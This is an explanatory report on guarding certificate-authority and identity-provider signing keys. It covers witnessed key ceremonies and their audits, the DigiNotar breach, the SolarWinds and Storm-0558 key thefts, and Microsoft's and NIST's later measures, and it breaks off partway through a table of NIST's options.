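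The custodians check the key's type and size before the operator proceeds, because the choice can last for decades. A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and ECDSA. Fifteen months after the Utah ceremony, Let's Encrypt announced that it was speeding up its move to website certificates that use ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum attacks. Gable had expected the next root ceremony in about 2030.

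The operator next exports the public key and calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file. This is usually a SHA-256 hash, which has 64 characters. One person reads the hash aloud while the others follow along on their own copies, and they write it in the log.

Comparing the hash of the public key in the HSM with the hash of the key in the certificate guards against malicious software on the laptop that swaps one public key for another. If the hashes match, no swap has taken place. A swap would be most dangerous with an issuing CA's key, because the root would sign a certificate for the attacker's public key, and the attacker, who holds the matching private key, would then control a trusted issuing CA.

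People have to compare all 64 characters of the hash, because a tired reader might check only the first eight, and an attacker can find a key whose hash matches those after about four billion attempts on average. Calculating the hash on a second computer is also wise, since an infected laptop could display the same false value twice. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* recounts that no step in the Indian CA eMudhra's April 2025 ceremony compared the certified keys with the generated ones, and that the flaw went unreported for about 18 months.

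The hashes also tie the audit report to particular files. BDO lists the fingerprints of both root certificates, and Bureau Veritas gives one hash for each Actalis certificate and another for the public key inside it. The certificate hash and the key hash serve different purposes, because a cross-sign has its own fingerprint but contains the same public key as the root's original certificate.

### Signing the certificates

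Each new root signs its own certificate first, and then the certificates of its issuing CAs. Before each signature the participants read the name, the dates and the permitted uses, because they cannot edit a certificate after it is signed. The plan for Utah also called for Let's Encrypt's two existing roots, created in 2015 and 2020, because only they could issue the cross-signs. Staff therefore had to handle the keys of roots that browsers already trusted, as well as the new keys.

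Eight months after the ceremony, Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) reported that the cross-signs lacked a field stating that the certificate is for identifying servers. Common CA Database policy had required this field in new cross-signs since 15 June 2025, less than three months before the ceremony. Let's Encrypt briefly stopped issuing certificates, then revoked the cross-signs and signed replacements with the old roots. Website certificates remained valid, but the CA advised some customers to renew theirs so that their servers would send the corrected chain.

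A witness's check that the operator follows the script cannot reveal a rule that the script's writers missed. In December 2025 the documentation for Let's Encrypt's ceremony program still described cross-signs as certificates without this field, although the program always adds it to certificates for issuing CAs. Gable's preview had invited outsiders to look for this sort of mistake, but it did not prevent this one.

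Actalis generated six roots and no issuing CAs. This left fewer steps to get wrong, but Actalis will need at least one more signing session before the roots can be used. Starfield's main script covered both the roots and the issuing CAs beneath them, and a separate procedure produced the roots' revocation lists.

### Backing up, sealing and signing off

The team backs up the key before putting the HSM away. Starfield's procedures include copying a partition to a backup HSM, and the key should travel between the two devices only in encrypted form. A careful team then restores the copy and compares its public key's hash with the one read out earlier, because a backup that nobody has restored may be unusable. The log records how many copies exist. An unrecorded copy would let someone use the root key years later without opening the safe.

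Files that must enter and leave the room are the one path an air gap leaves open, and Starfield has a written procedure for transferring them by USB stick.

The operator deactivates the keys and switches everything off. The custodians seal the HSM, the backups and the cards in numbered bags, write the numbers in the log, and sign it. At the next ceremony, someone checks the bags against the log, and a mismatched number or a torn seal shows that somebody has accessed the bags since the last one. The cards, the HSM and the backups should go to different safes, or a single burglary could yield all of them.

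CCAT has a simpler procedure. The root HSM goes into a safe with the sheets of serial numbers and PINs, so anyone who opens the safe has both the device and the means to use it. However, if the HSM ever leaves the safe under uncontrolled conditions, CCAT treats it as compromised, and the team must repeat the ceremony with new hardware.

Encryption Consulting says a ceremony produces an evidence package as well as the keys and certificates. The package typically contains the initialled script, the log, the video and the bag numbers. The auditor's public report is much shorter.

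### What the auditor reports

BDO USA's *Report of the Independent Accountant*, dated 30 September 2025, gives an opinion on a management declaration signed by Josh Aas, the executive director of Let's Encrypt. Aas declared that the team had performed every procedure in the script in a physically secure place, using suitable HSMs and trusted staff under multi-person control and split knowledge. BDO concluded that the declaration was "fairly stated, in all material respects".

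BDO reviewed the plan and compared the script with industry practice, and its staff watched all the procedures in person in Utah. During the ceremony, it also tested the controls over the private keys, the backup copies, and the physical keys, tokens and passwords that give access to them.

BDO's opinion covers only the two roots, not the six issuing CAs or the cross-signs, so the fault that surfaced in May 2026 lay outside it. BDO also expresses no view on any of Let's Encrypt's services apart from key generation in Utah. Its report shows that more than one person had control, but omits the headcount, the quorum, the HSM model and firmware version, and the location of the backups. Publishing the custodians' names would help anyone who wanted to bribe or threaten them, but there is less reason to withhold the size of the quorum.

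Schellman's *Root Key Generation Ceremony Independent Assurance Report* (2024) covers five roots that the CA IdenTrust generated in Salt Lake City. Its sentences are almost the same as BDO's because both firms worked from the same WebTrust criterion for key generation. Schellman also warns that only IdenTrust's management may rely on the report, which is odd because browser makers need this type of document to decide whether to trust a root.

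The other two reports from 2025 fill different gaps:

| | Let's Encrypt | Starfield | Actalis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 September 2025 | 27–28 August 2025 | 28 February 2025 |
| Place | Utah | Phoenix, Arizona | Ponte San Pietro and Arezzo, Italy |
| Auditor | BDO USA | Schellman | Bureau Veritas |
| Audit scheme | WebTrust | WebTrust | ETSI |
| Roots covered | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Auditor in the room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
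| Staff taking part | Not given | Not given | 8 |
| Script | One, dated the day of the ceremony | One main script and 11 named procedures | One, not named |
| Quorum | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The Starfield report gives the most detail about how the staff organised the work. The terms "Luna" and "SA7" in the procedure titles suggest that the hardware came from a line of HSMs made by Thales. The procedures' dates show that Starfield had revised most of them that summer but had last changed the one for signing an issuing CA's certificate in June 2024. Two procedures, for generating the roots and for backing up a partition, appear twice in the list, and Schellman does not explain whether the staff performed them twice or someone copied the lines by mistake.

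Of the three auditors, only Bureau Veritas gives a headcount. It found no breach of the rules, but its own document has errors. The covering letter gives the length as 13 pages while the footers show 18, and a line about the template still has a placeholder instead of a date. Bureau Veritas also names two sites without specifying which hosted the ceremony.

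## How did DigiNotar lose control of its keys?

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that kept its private keys in HSMs in a guarded room. To reach them, staff had to pass through a pair of interlocking doors, scan a hand and type a PIN. In July 2011 an intruder working over the internet used those keys to sign at least 531 certificates that DigiNotar had not approved. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

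*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm Fox-IT, gives the fullest account. DigiNotar called in Fox-IT on 30 August 2011, and the Dutch interior ministry soon took over the investigation. Fox-IT copied disks from 265 systems, but the intruder had full administrator rights on the CA servers and had deleted records there, so several of the report's figures are minimums.

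DigiNotar sold certificates for websites and for legally binding electronic signatures. It also issued certificates under PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's scheme. Citizens' logins, vehicle registration and the property register relied on that scheme.

### From a web server to the CA servers

The intruder got in on 17 June 2011 through two public web servers. Both ran an outdated version of DotNetNuke, a program for managing websites, with publicly known security holes. The intruder added simple file manager scripts to bring in tools and carry out stolen files. A configuration file on one server held the user name and password for a database in DigiNotar's office network. The firewall let the web server connect to that database, and by that evening the intruder was running programs on the database server.

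The CA servers were harder to reach. DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments and put these servers, with their HSM, in one that had no direct connection to the internet. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the layout matched good practice but found that DigiNotar had not strictly enforced it and that the firewall had many exceptions. On 1 July, suspicious traffic from a staff workstation appeared inside the CA segment. Hoogstraaten's team never examined that workstation, and nobody has established how the intruder reached the segment.

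Once inside, the intruder needed a way to operate the machines from abroad. The firewall let some internal machines connect to the public web servers on port 443, the port normally used for encrypted web pages. Small programs written for DigiNotar's network opened such connections and carried remote desktop sessions back through them. The intruder could then use a CA server's screen and mouse without entering the guarded room.

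All the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, a group of machines administered together. SiliconANGLE (2011), summarising the interim report *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), noted that one compromised administrator account therefore controlled everything, and that the password was easy to crack. The intruder was using a domain administrator's rights by the early hours of 2 July.

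The intruder then took eight days to get a usable certificate. On the first night, the intruder opened the management pages on the root CA's server and probably crashed a program there. Later attempts included resubmitting old certificate requests outside office hours. The intruder first succeeded at 13:05 on 10 July, obtaining a certificate valid for every address under google.com.

That certificate came from a server that hosted CAs for some of DigiNotar's important clients. The logs record 85 rogue certificates there, all from the same day. A second server, which handled public websites, issued 198 that evening and 124 more on both 18 and 20 July, for a total of 446. The certificates named Google, Skype, Facebook, Twitter, the CIA and the Tor anonymity network, among others. Another 187 carried names such as "VeriSign Root CA", after real CAs, but none of the certificates that the team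 recovered had the field that would let its holder act as a CA.

The figure of 531 covers only certificates with conspicuous names. If the intruder also issued some in the names of ordinary Dutch companies, the investigators could not easily have identified them.

### Why the HSM signed

At DigiNotar, a customer's certificate request went from the website into an administrative program, where two people had to approve it. An employee in a separate room then sent the approved request to a CA server, whose software had the HSM sign it automatically. The intruder was already on the CA server, past these human checks. The HSM had no information about approvals and signed what the CA server sent.

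The last barrier was the HSM, which would sign only with an active key. To activate a key, an authorised employee had to insert a smartcard into the device and enter a PIN. An intruder in another country could not do that, but needed neither the card nor the PIN if an employee had left the key active.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues found evidence of active keys in the CA server logs. A CA signs its lists of revoked certificates with the same private key that it uses to sign certificates. The logs on six of the eight CA servers showed that the software produced these lists automatically at regular intervals, which it could do only if the keys were active. The team counted 62 CAs with automatic lists, 27 of them on a test server. The other 35 included DigiNotar Root CA and DigiNotar Root CA G2, whose keys were at the top of the company's hierarchy.

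An issuing CA normally keeps its key permanently active, but a root CA doesn't need to. Hoogstraaten and colleagues do not explain why DigiNotar kept its root keys permanently active, but generating revocation lists automatically would have saved staff from entering the guarded room for each one.

The details of how keys were activated are still unclear. The investigators left open whether the system could start up unattended and reactivate keys, and whether one card could activate several keys. According to them, a card had to be in the HSM for the key to work, which suggests that cards stayed in the device for long periods.

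Investigators found no sign that the intruder had copied a key, and the HSM was designed never to release a key in readable form. Some of the files through which a CA server communicated with the HSM had suspicious dates from the night of 2 July. The manufacturer confirmed that the files matched its originals, although the intruder could have altered them and later restored the originals.

### What DigiNotar could not prove

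To decide which CAs were still trustworthy, the investigators needed to know which keys had been active between 1 July and the end of the intrusion. DigiNotar could not produce a record of when anyone had inserted or removed a smartcard. The HSM kept its own logs only briefly and lost them whenever it was switched off. Its maker recommended copying them to a separate server, but DigiNotar had not done so, and the logs were gone before Fox-IT arrived.

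The CA software kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled. On the server for government and qualified certificates (those for legally binding signatures), somebody had turned logging off for eight hours on 2 July. The logs could therefore reveal an attack but not rule one out. The databases also contained 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate, including seven on the root CA's server and two on the server for government certificates. Some may have come from software errors or abandoned requests.

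The CA software may also have allowed the intruder to copy an existing certificate's serial number and dates onto a new one with a different public key. If so, a certificate dated 2009 could have been a forgery from July 2011. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that no certificate from the affected CAs could be trusted, whatever its date.

The investigators made one exception, for the CAs that served CCV, a payment company whose certificates secured card transactions in shops. DigiNotar told them that the smartcard for these CAs had been in a vault throughout the intrusion. They had little independent evidence for this. The CCV server's log showed no activity from 17 June to 22 July and no automatically generated revocation lists, but the intruder had broken into that server and installed a password-cracking tool on it.

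The server for the Dutch taxi-driver registration scheme shows how much the vault mattered. Its log was equally quiet for the first weeks and showed no automatic lists. But DigiNotar had no account of where the server's card had been, and the databases contained 24 unexplained serial numbers, so the investigators did not clear the server.

The CCV exemption is reasonable, but it relies mostly on DigiNotar's own account. A signed vault register would have been better evidence, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues mention none. If one card could activate several keys, another card might also have activated CCV's key. DigiNotar had a standby CCV server and another HSM at its second site, which the team did not investigate thoroughly.

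Three other systems, the one used for the Dutch tax administration and two private CAs, kept their certificates when DigiNotar revoked most of the rest on 1 November. The tax administration added security measures and accepted what it considered a minimal remaining risk, and the private CAs stayed in service on the same basis.

### Discovery and collapse

DigiNotar had a daily test that compared the certificates its CAs had issued with its back-office records. The test had stopped working, and when staff restored it on 19 July, it immediately showed certificates with no matching record. Staff revoked the ones they could find. The next morning, when they started the console on one server, the software issued the last batch of 124 certificates. DigiNotar described these as copies of the previous batch that it had kept from being published. An outside security firm reported on 27 July, and DigiNotar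 believed it had contained the problem.

DigiNotar's staff had missed a second certificate for google.com because the only trace of its serial number was in a deleted database file. From 4 August an attacker used this certificate against people in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker probably planted false entries in internet address directories, so that people who typed a Google address reached an impostor site. The rogue certificate made the site look genuine, and visitors may have exposed their passwords and the contents of their email.

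Many browsers checked whether DigiNotar had revoked the certificate by sending its serial number to the company's online status service. The service answered "good" for any serial number the company had not revoked, which was standard at the time. It gave that answer 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses, and about 95% of the requests came from Iran. The number of victims is uncertain because several people may share one address, one person may use several, and some older browsers did not make the check.

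A Gmail user in Iran exposed the attack on 28 August by posting a warning from Google's Chrome browser on a support forum. Chrome had extra information about Google's own certificates, so it rejected this one even though a trusted CA had signed it. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the following evening. Its software had no record of the certificate, so staff had to create another with the same serial number and revoke that one.

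DigiNotar had known of the break-in for 40 days when the forum post appeared. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists the failure to alert customers and authorities immediately among the main problems in the case. The Dutch government's computer emergency team contacted DigiNotar on 29 August only after a tip from its German counterpart, and DigiNotar did not report the crime to the police until 5 September.

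The government publicly withdrew its trust on 3 September, after Fox-IT found that the intruder had reached the server for government certificates. Most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar then dropped it. The regulator OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of qualified signatures on 14 September, and the company filed for bankruptcy five days later.

### The audits and the inquiries

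DigiNotar's business depended on outside approval. OPTA had registered it, the government had admitted it to PKIoverheid, and browser makers had added its root to their trusted lists. PricewaterhouseCoopers reportedly audited it against ETSI TS 101 456, a European standard for CAs that issue qualified certificates. Hoogstraaten and colleagues do not discuss the audits, so it is unclear from their work whether the auditor ever looked at how long keys stayed active.

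The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* looks mainly at the government, examining how public bodies protect their digital communication with citizens. According to the Dutch trade publication Computable, the Board concluded in June 2012 that some public bodies could not guarantee their digital safety. It held the people who run those bodies directly responsible, and found that they were much too far removed from the problem and gave too little direction. The title of the Board's report, as given in the minister's letter to parliament (Plasterk, 2012, *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*), translates roughly as "The DigiNotar incident: why digital safety too rarely reaches the boardroom".

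Supervision was also weak. According to *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a Dutch report on whether the government had acted adequately, the criteria for supervision were unclear. SCL's legal commentary *The DigiNotar Case* considers whether DigiNotar merely complied badly, in which case tighter supervision might help, or whether the system itself was at fault. It argues that the EU regulation then under discussion would not have fixed the systemic failures.

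There is evidence that both poor security at DigiNotar and the design of the browser trust system were at fault. DigiNotar had unpatched web servers and a weak administrator password, ordinary lapses that a competent inspection could have caught. But a browser in 2011 would generally accept a certificate for google.com from any CA it trusted, so Google's users depended on a Dutch company that Google had no dealings with.

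### Would better controls have changed the outcome?

The table sets the main controls of a public CA against what DigiNotar had in 2011.

| Control | At DigiNotar | Would it have prevented the Google certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| HSM | Present | No |
| Offline root | Absent | No |
| Quorum to activate a key | None described; one card and a PIN | No, if the key then stayed active |
| Log of smartcard use | No record produced | No |
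| Separate logging | For the firewall, but not for the CA software or HSM | Only if someone had acted on the logs |
| Witnessed key generation | Not known | No |
| Annual audit | Reportedly passed | Possibly, if it had tested the network |

The HSM still limited the harm. If DigiNotar had kept its keys in files on the CA servers, the intruder could have copied them in July and kept signing certificates from anywhere, long after losing access to the network. The last known rogue certificate dates from 20 July, when the intruder still had access.

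An offline root would have helped mainly after the breach. All 531 known rogue certificates came from six issuing CAs, which would have been online even under today's rules. With an untouched root, DigiNotar could have revoked those six and certified replacements. It could also have shown that the intruder had not used the root to create a new CA. Investigators found no evidence of such a CA but could not rule it out.

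This separation helped PKIoverheid. The Dutch state owned the scheme's root and DigiNotar held only a subordinate CA beneath it, so the government could cut off DigiNotar without giving up the root. DigiNotar's own root had no such protection. Even if that root had been offline, though, browser makers might have stopped trusting DigiNotar because it had hidden the break-in for weeks.

A quorum required only for activation stops protecting a key once the key is active. If DigiNotar had required three people with three cards to activate its keys and then left them active for months, the intruder could still have used them. Requiring a quorum for each signature would have blocked the attack, but an issuing CA cannot work that way. A root CA can, provided that the custodians deactivate the key before they leave the room.

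A paper log of card use would not have stopped any certificate from being issued, but it could have reduced the number of CAs distrusted afterwards. Hoogstraaten and colleagues note that an offline record could have shown that some CAs were beyond the intruder's reach. The benefit at DigiNotar would have been small, because the log would have confirmed that most of the keys were active all the time. It might have cleared the taxi scheme and a few others, and it would have provided stronger evidence for the CCV exemption.

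Separate logging could have done more, but it was of limited use without alerts. DigiNotar's firewall logs were on their own management server and held more than 112 million entries for June and July. Investigators used them to trace the intruder's route. The logs also recorded a CA server contacting one of the compromised web servers three times a day at fixed times from 4 July, but nobody noticed because DigiNotar had no alert for that kind of traffic.

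DigiNotar's CA software logged the name on each certificate but not its serial number, which a CA needs to revoke it. For 198 of the 531 rogue certificates, investigators had a log entry but not the certificate itself. An intact copy of the log on another server would have given DigiNotar a more reliable count of the rogue certificates, but not their serial numbers.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues do not describe how DigiNotar generated its keys. A witnessed ceremony would not have stopped the intruder, who misused sound keys years after they were created.

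The audit had the best chance of preventing the break-in, because an auditor could have examined both the network and the keys. A test of the public web servers would probably have found the outdated software. An auditor who asked for the record of the root key's last activation would have learned that there was no record and that the key was always active. These checks are easy to think of in hindsight. DigiNotar would have passed an audit that checked only whether the room was locked and the HSM was certified.

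The daily comparison of certificates with back-office records uncovered the intrusion and cost very little. If it had been working on 11 July, DigiNotar could have discovered rogue certificates a day after the first was issued and before the two later batches. The comparison would still have missed any certificate whose record the intruder had already deleted.

On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar set its online status service to answer "revoked" for every serial number that was not in its own records. This covered the unknown rogue certificates as well as the known ones. Doing so in July would have helped only partly, because an attacker who controls a victim's connection can block the check, and many browsers at the time continued connecting if they got no answer.

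Prompt disclosure would have been more reliable. Browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days of learning about the Google certificate, and they did not need the certificate's serial number to do so. DigiNotar found the intrusion on 19 July and the mass attack in Iran began on 4 August, so the company had 16 days to warn browser makers.

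## How do companies hold their identity keys?

DigiNotar kept its keys in HSMs, so the intruder could use them but apparently could not copy them. Many companies start with less protection, because the software that signs their login tokens usually creates its own key during installation and keeps it on an ordinary server, where anyone with enough administrator rights can copy it. The company has to buy and connect an HSM separately. If it rents its identity provider as a cloud service, the supplier decides where the key is kept.

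### Keys on the company's own servers

Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) is Microsoft's identity provider for companies that run their own, and it relies on the directory to check each login. According to Microsoft's *Best practices for securing Active Directory Federation Services*, the token-signing keys in a default installation stay on the federation servers on the internal network and never reach the internet-facing proxies. This describes normal operation, and nothing in the hardware prevents an intruder from copying the keys.

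AD FS stores its key, encrypted, in a configuration database so that several servers can share it. The secret that decrypts the key is in the directory, where the AD FS service account (the account the program runs under) can read it. An intruder who controls that account or administers the directory can collect the encrypted key and the secret, decrypt the key and use it elsewhere. A company may also supply its own key. Microsoft's *Token-Signing Certificates*, an older page, says the service account then needs access to the private key in the server's certificate store, so the account is just as useful to a thief.

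Microsoft recommends an HSM for these keys, and several manufacturers sell one that works with AD FS. The company creates the certificates with the manufacturer's tools and specifies them in the command that installs AD FS. AD FS replaces the keys it generates about once a year, but a company that supplies its own, as it does with an HSM, has to manage the replacement. Microsoft suggests setting a calendar reminder, because an expired certificate breaks every login that depends on it.

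*Microsoft AD FS*, Thales' guide to connecting its HSMs, says the keys will no longer be exposed on the AD FS server. That would stop an intruder from copying them. But the server must be able to request signatures at any hour, with no custodian present, so an intruder who controls it can request them too, as happened at DigiNotar.

The rest of Microsoft's advice concerns ordinary server administration. Microsoft recommends that companies limit who has administrator rights, give the service account a password of more than 25 characters, and send detailed logs to a separate monitoring system. None of these steps requires two people to act together.

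A company that connects an HSM to PingFederate, Ping Identity's commercial identity provider, can still leave important keys outside the device. PingFederate stores private keys in a connected HSM and signs with them there. However, Ping Identity's *Third-party cryptographic solutions* describes an exception for OAuth and OpenID Connect, the newer token formats. By default, even in HSM mode, the PingFederate servers generate the keys for those tokens themselves and hold them in memory. To move them into the HSM, the administrator has to turn on a separate option called static keys.

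A key in memory is harder to steal than one in a file, because the thief needs access to a running server, not just an old backup disk. The server's administrators could still read it. A company that tells an auditor it uses an HSM may therefore be protecting the keys for its older applications but not its newer ones. Speed is one likely reason for the default. Ping Identity warns that an HSM can slow PingFederate down, depending on the device and the network connection to it.

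Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity provider, stores its signing keys in its database by default. Anyone with a copy of the database can then forge logins, so the company has to guard its backups as carefully as the server. Keycloak also relies on administrators to replace the keys. *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026) compares Keycloak with NIST's draft advice on tokens and notes that automatic replacement was still a request on the developers' task list in January 2026.

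Shibboleth, which many universities run, writes its signing key to a file on the server during installation. The accompanying certificate is valid for twenty years by default, the same as a Let's Encrypt root certificate. This long validity period reflects how hard the key is to change, since hundreds of other institutions may have stored the public key, and any that miss the change will reject the university's logins.

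### Keys that a supplier holds

Entra ID (Microsoft's cloud identity provider), Okta and Google Workspace sign tokens for their customers. A customer setting up a new application only downloads a certificate containing the public key and gives it to the application. The customer doesn't choose the hardware that stores the private key, attend the key's creation or hold any of the smart cards.

This arrangement is sensible for most companies because a supplier with thousands of customers can afford equipment and specialists that a firm of 300 people can't. But a theft from the supplier may expose many customers at once, and each customer has little evidence of how the supplier guards its key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid observe that even US federal agencies do not always have the visibility they need into the services they buy.

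Galluzzo and Regenscheid divide the work between supplier and customer. The supplier usually runs the token service, signs the tokens and secures the underlying machines. The customer sets the access rules, requires strong logins, protects the passwords and keys of its own applications, and responds to incidents. They have to cooperate on logs because each sees only part of an attack.

How often the key changes depends mostly on the token format. Applications that use OpenID Connect fetch the current public key from a web address, so the supplier can introduce a new one without asking anyone. Okta does this about four times a year. With SAML, someone usually has to install a new certificate in each application by hand, so certificates last much longer, by default three years in Entra ID, five in Google Workspace and ten in Okta.

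A customer can shorten those periods, but a company with 200 SAML applications would need to update 200 settings, some of them controlled by other firms. If an administrator changes an application's key at the identity provider first, employees can't log in to that application until someone updates its setting too. Administrators understandably leave the certificate alone until it is about to expire.

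### The internal certificate authority

Many companies run their internal certificate authority on Active Directory Certificate Services (AD CS), which comes with Windows Server. By default, AD CS holds its keys very differently from a public CA.

Microsoft's *Securing PKI*, written for versions of Windows Server up to 2012 R2, explains that without an HSM, Windows encrypts the CA's private key with the credentials of the local computer account and marks the key as exportable. Anyone who logs in to the server as a local administrator can then export the key with standard tools and use it on another computer. Marking the key "not exportable" does little to prevent this, and Microsoft warns administrators not to rely on it.

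Microsoft recommends an HSM for every CA that protects real company resources. It advises against moving an existing software key into one, because nobody can show that no other copy exists. Building a new hierarchy with keys generated inside the HSM is safer, but it requires replacing certificates on every device and server that relied on the old hierarchy, which may explain why companies keep old keys.

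The same guidance contains a quorum scheme that a company could adopt without involving a public CA. The HSM requires three of six cards. Three departments, such as the CA's administrators, information security and operations security, each receive one main card and one backup, which they store in separate places. If a whole set of three cards is lost, the remaining three are enough to use the key.

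Microsoft points out that the scheme does not strictly require all three departments, because a department that gets hold of both its cards needs only one more from another department. Requiring five cards would force all three to take part, since two departments have only four between them, but the company could then lose only one card and still meet the quorum. Microsoft's solution is to keep the quorum at three and control access to the places where the cards are stored, for example by having storage staff check the identity of two representatives before anyone can take a card out.

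Companies often don't follow even the basic advice. In *Secure Configuration and Hardening of Active Directory Certificate Services*, Arestia (2025) draws on dozens of customer visits with Microsoft's incident response team. He is consistently surprised by how many customers run a root CA that is fully connected to their network and, in most cases, to the internet. They usually explain that they inherited the system and that the people who built it have left. The longest validity period he has seen on a CA certificate was 100 years.

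Arestia considers an offline root "non-negotiable". In his view, a server that has never been connected to a network doesn't need security updates or constant monitoring, because an attacker would have to enter the data centre, open a locked cabinet and log in at the machine. He suggests signing the root's revocation list every 12 to 18 months and holding an annual witnessed signing session, which would also train new staff.

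This is close in spirit to the public practice but less strict in the details. In his advice on updates, Arestia gives little weight to the removable drives that carry files in and out. He recommends copying the CA's certificates, private keys and database to a USB drive whenever the root is switched on, and storing the drive in a fire safe. If the company has no HSM, someone who opens that safe could leave with the root key, protected at most by a password. A public CA would need at least two people in trusted roles to make or restore such a copy.

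The link between the CA and the directory is a more common weakness than a poor safe. By default, the directory's most senior administrators also have rights over AD CS and the templates that determine who may request which certificates. Arestia therefore advises treating the CA as compromised whenever an intruder has gained one of those administrator accounts, even if nobody saw the intruder on the CA. The company should then rebuild at least the issuing CAs, and also the root if it was online and part of the same Windows domain.

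AD CS has a setting that stops the person who configures the CA from also approving certificates. Arestia finds that customers usually bypass it or consider it unnecessary. Anyone who holds both roles when the setting takes effect loses the use of both, and Arestia says he locked himself out this way before he joined Microsoft. The server also doesn't record what the CA does until an administrator selects the events in the CA's own settings and then changes the Windows audit policy.

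### Two thefts of signing keys

The intruders in the SolarWinds campaign exploited how companies held their AD FS keys. They inserted malicious code into an update for Orion, SolarWinds' network monitoring software, and used it to enter the networks of selected customers. At some of these customers, they copied the AD FS token-signing key and used it to forge tokens that cloud services such as Microsoft 365 accepted.

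If the key had been in an HSM, the intruders would have had to keep their access to the AD FS server and sign the tokens there, where they might leave traces and the victim could shut them out. With a copied key, they could keep signing tokens after the victim had cleaned every server. To end the access, the victim had to replace the key twice, because AD FS normally keeps the previous key alongside the new one and relying parties may continue to accept it.

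Microsoft now recommends an Entra ID setting that limits what an intruder can do with a stolen AD FS key. A token from AD FS can state that the employee has already passed a second login check. With the setting on, Entra ID rejects that claim and carries out its own check whenever an application's access policy requires one, so a forger would also need the employee's phone or passkey. The setting does not protect applications without such a policy, or those that accept AD FS tokens directly. Microsoft also advises companies to set an alert for any change to the trust between AD FS and Entra ID, since an intruder could add a key there instead of stealing one.

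The second theft, from Microsoft, came to light in 2023. Storm-0558, a hacking group that Microsoft links to China, had obtained a key for signing logins to personal accounts such as Outlook.com. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* reports that the group entered the email of 22 organisations, including several federal agencies. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in 2024 on how Microsoft had managed the key.

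Microsoft created a signing key for personal accounts in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. The company replaced signing keys for business accounts automatically, but staff replaced those for personal accounts by hand. After a manual replacement contributed to a large outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing the personal-account keys altogether. It also had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

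The Board could not establish how Storm-0558 got the key, because Microsoft did not know. In September 2023 Microsoft proposed that a crashed program had saved the contents of its memory, including the key, in a file that staff later moved to the ordinary corporate network. The group had compromised the account of an engineer on that network, who came from a company that Microsoft had acquired. But in March 2024 Microsoft acknowledged that it had not found such a file containing the key. According to the Board, the company considered 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had stolen the key when it was created.

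A key ceremony would probably not have prevented this theft, but its records could have narrowed the list. A witnessed log of the key's creation would have been evidence against the insider theory, and a register of copies would have shown where else to look. Public CAs have to keep such records. Without them, an investigation years later has to rely on whatever server logs remain.

Replacing the key regularly would have helped even more. If Microsoft had replaced it on schedule and relying parties had rejected the old one, a copy taken before 2021 would have been useless in 2023. A key stolen just before the attack would still have worked, but for less time.

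### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft has made protecting signing keys the first objective of its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. By September 2024 it had moved the access-token signing keys for Entra ID and for personal accounts into HSMs that generate, store and automatically replace them, in both its public and US government clouds.

The next stage was to secure the machines that send signing requests to the HSMs. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported that the company had moved the signing service for personal accounts to confidential virtual machines and was moving Entra ID's. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the memory, so someone who controls the physical host cannot simply read it. An HSM keeps the key from leaving, and the confidential virtual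 machine makes it harder to interfere with the software that controls what the key signs.

Microsoft's published figures show the progress:

| Measure | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra ID signing machines moved to confidential computing | Under way | About 95% | No figure in the announcement |
| Entra ID tokens for Microsoft's own apps checked by its standard software | 90% | More than 94% | No figure in the announcement |
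| Isolation of credentials between separate environments | About 94% | About 98% | 98.7% |

The November figures come from Microsoft's running summary of the programme, and the latest figures come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). The second row matters because the 2023 intruders also needed mail systems to accept a key of the wrong type. If every application checks tokens with the same well-maintained software, Microsoft has fewer places to make that mistake. The third row measures Microsoft's progress in removing credentials that could let an intruder move from one environment to another.

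Microsoft has also divided many of its signing keys so that each is valid for a smaller area, but it gives no percentage. For its own office systems, it has stopped using AD FS, which uses a software key by default.

Microsoft made all these measurements itself. The 95% figure for signing machines doesn't show what the remaining 5% could do. If they had access to the same keys, an attacker could target those machines. Because nobody has explained the theft, Microsoft can claim only that its changes address the routes it suspects the group used.

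Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the programme's objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. In the accompanying announcement, Microsoft argues that security foundations last only when they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited". Frequent automatic checks can find, within hours, a fault that a yearly audit would miss. But Microsoft runs these checks itself, whereas a public CA's auditor gives an outside opinion that browser makers can read. The two methods catch different failures, and a company could use both.

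### What NIST asks for

The US government developed its guidance on token-signing keys in response to these thefts. In November 2023 NIST added a control on identity providers to its main catalogue of security controls for federal systems. An optional extension to the control calls for organisations to securely generate and manage the keys that protect access tokens, and to guard them against disclosure and misuse. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft, IR 8587, gives detailed advice on how to do this. NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026, and it was still an initial public draft in May.

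The advice depends on how much harm a breach of the system could do, which agencies rate as low, moderate or high. For a low-rated system, the agency may keep the signing key in isolated software. From moderate upwards, it must store and use the key in hardware, and can choose between three methods:

| Method | How it protects the key | Main weakness | Allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | A separate device stores the key and signs | Cost and speed | All systems; compulsory for high |
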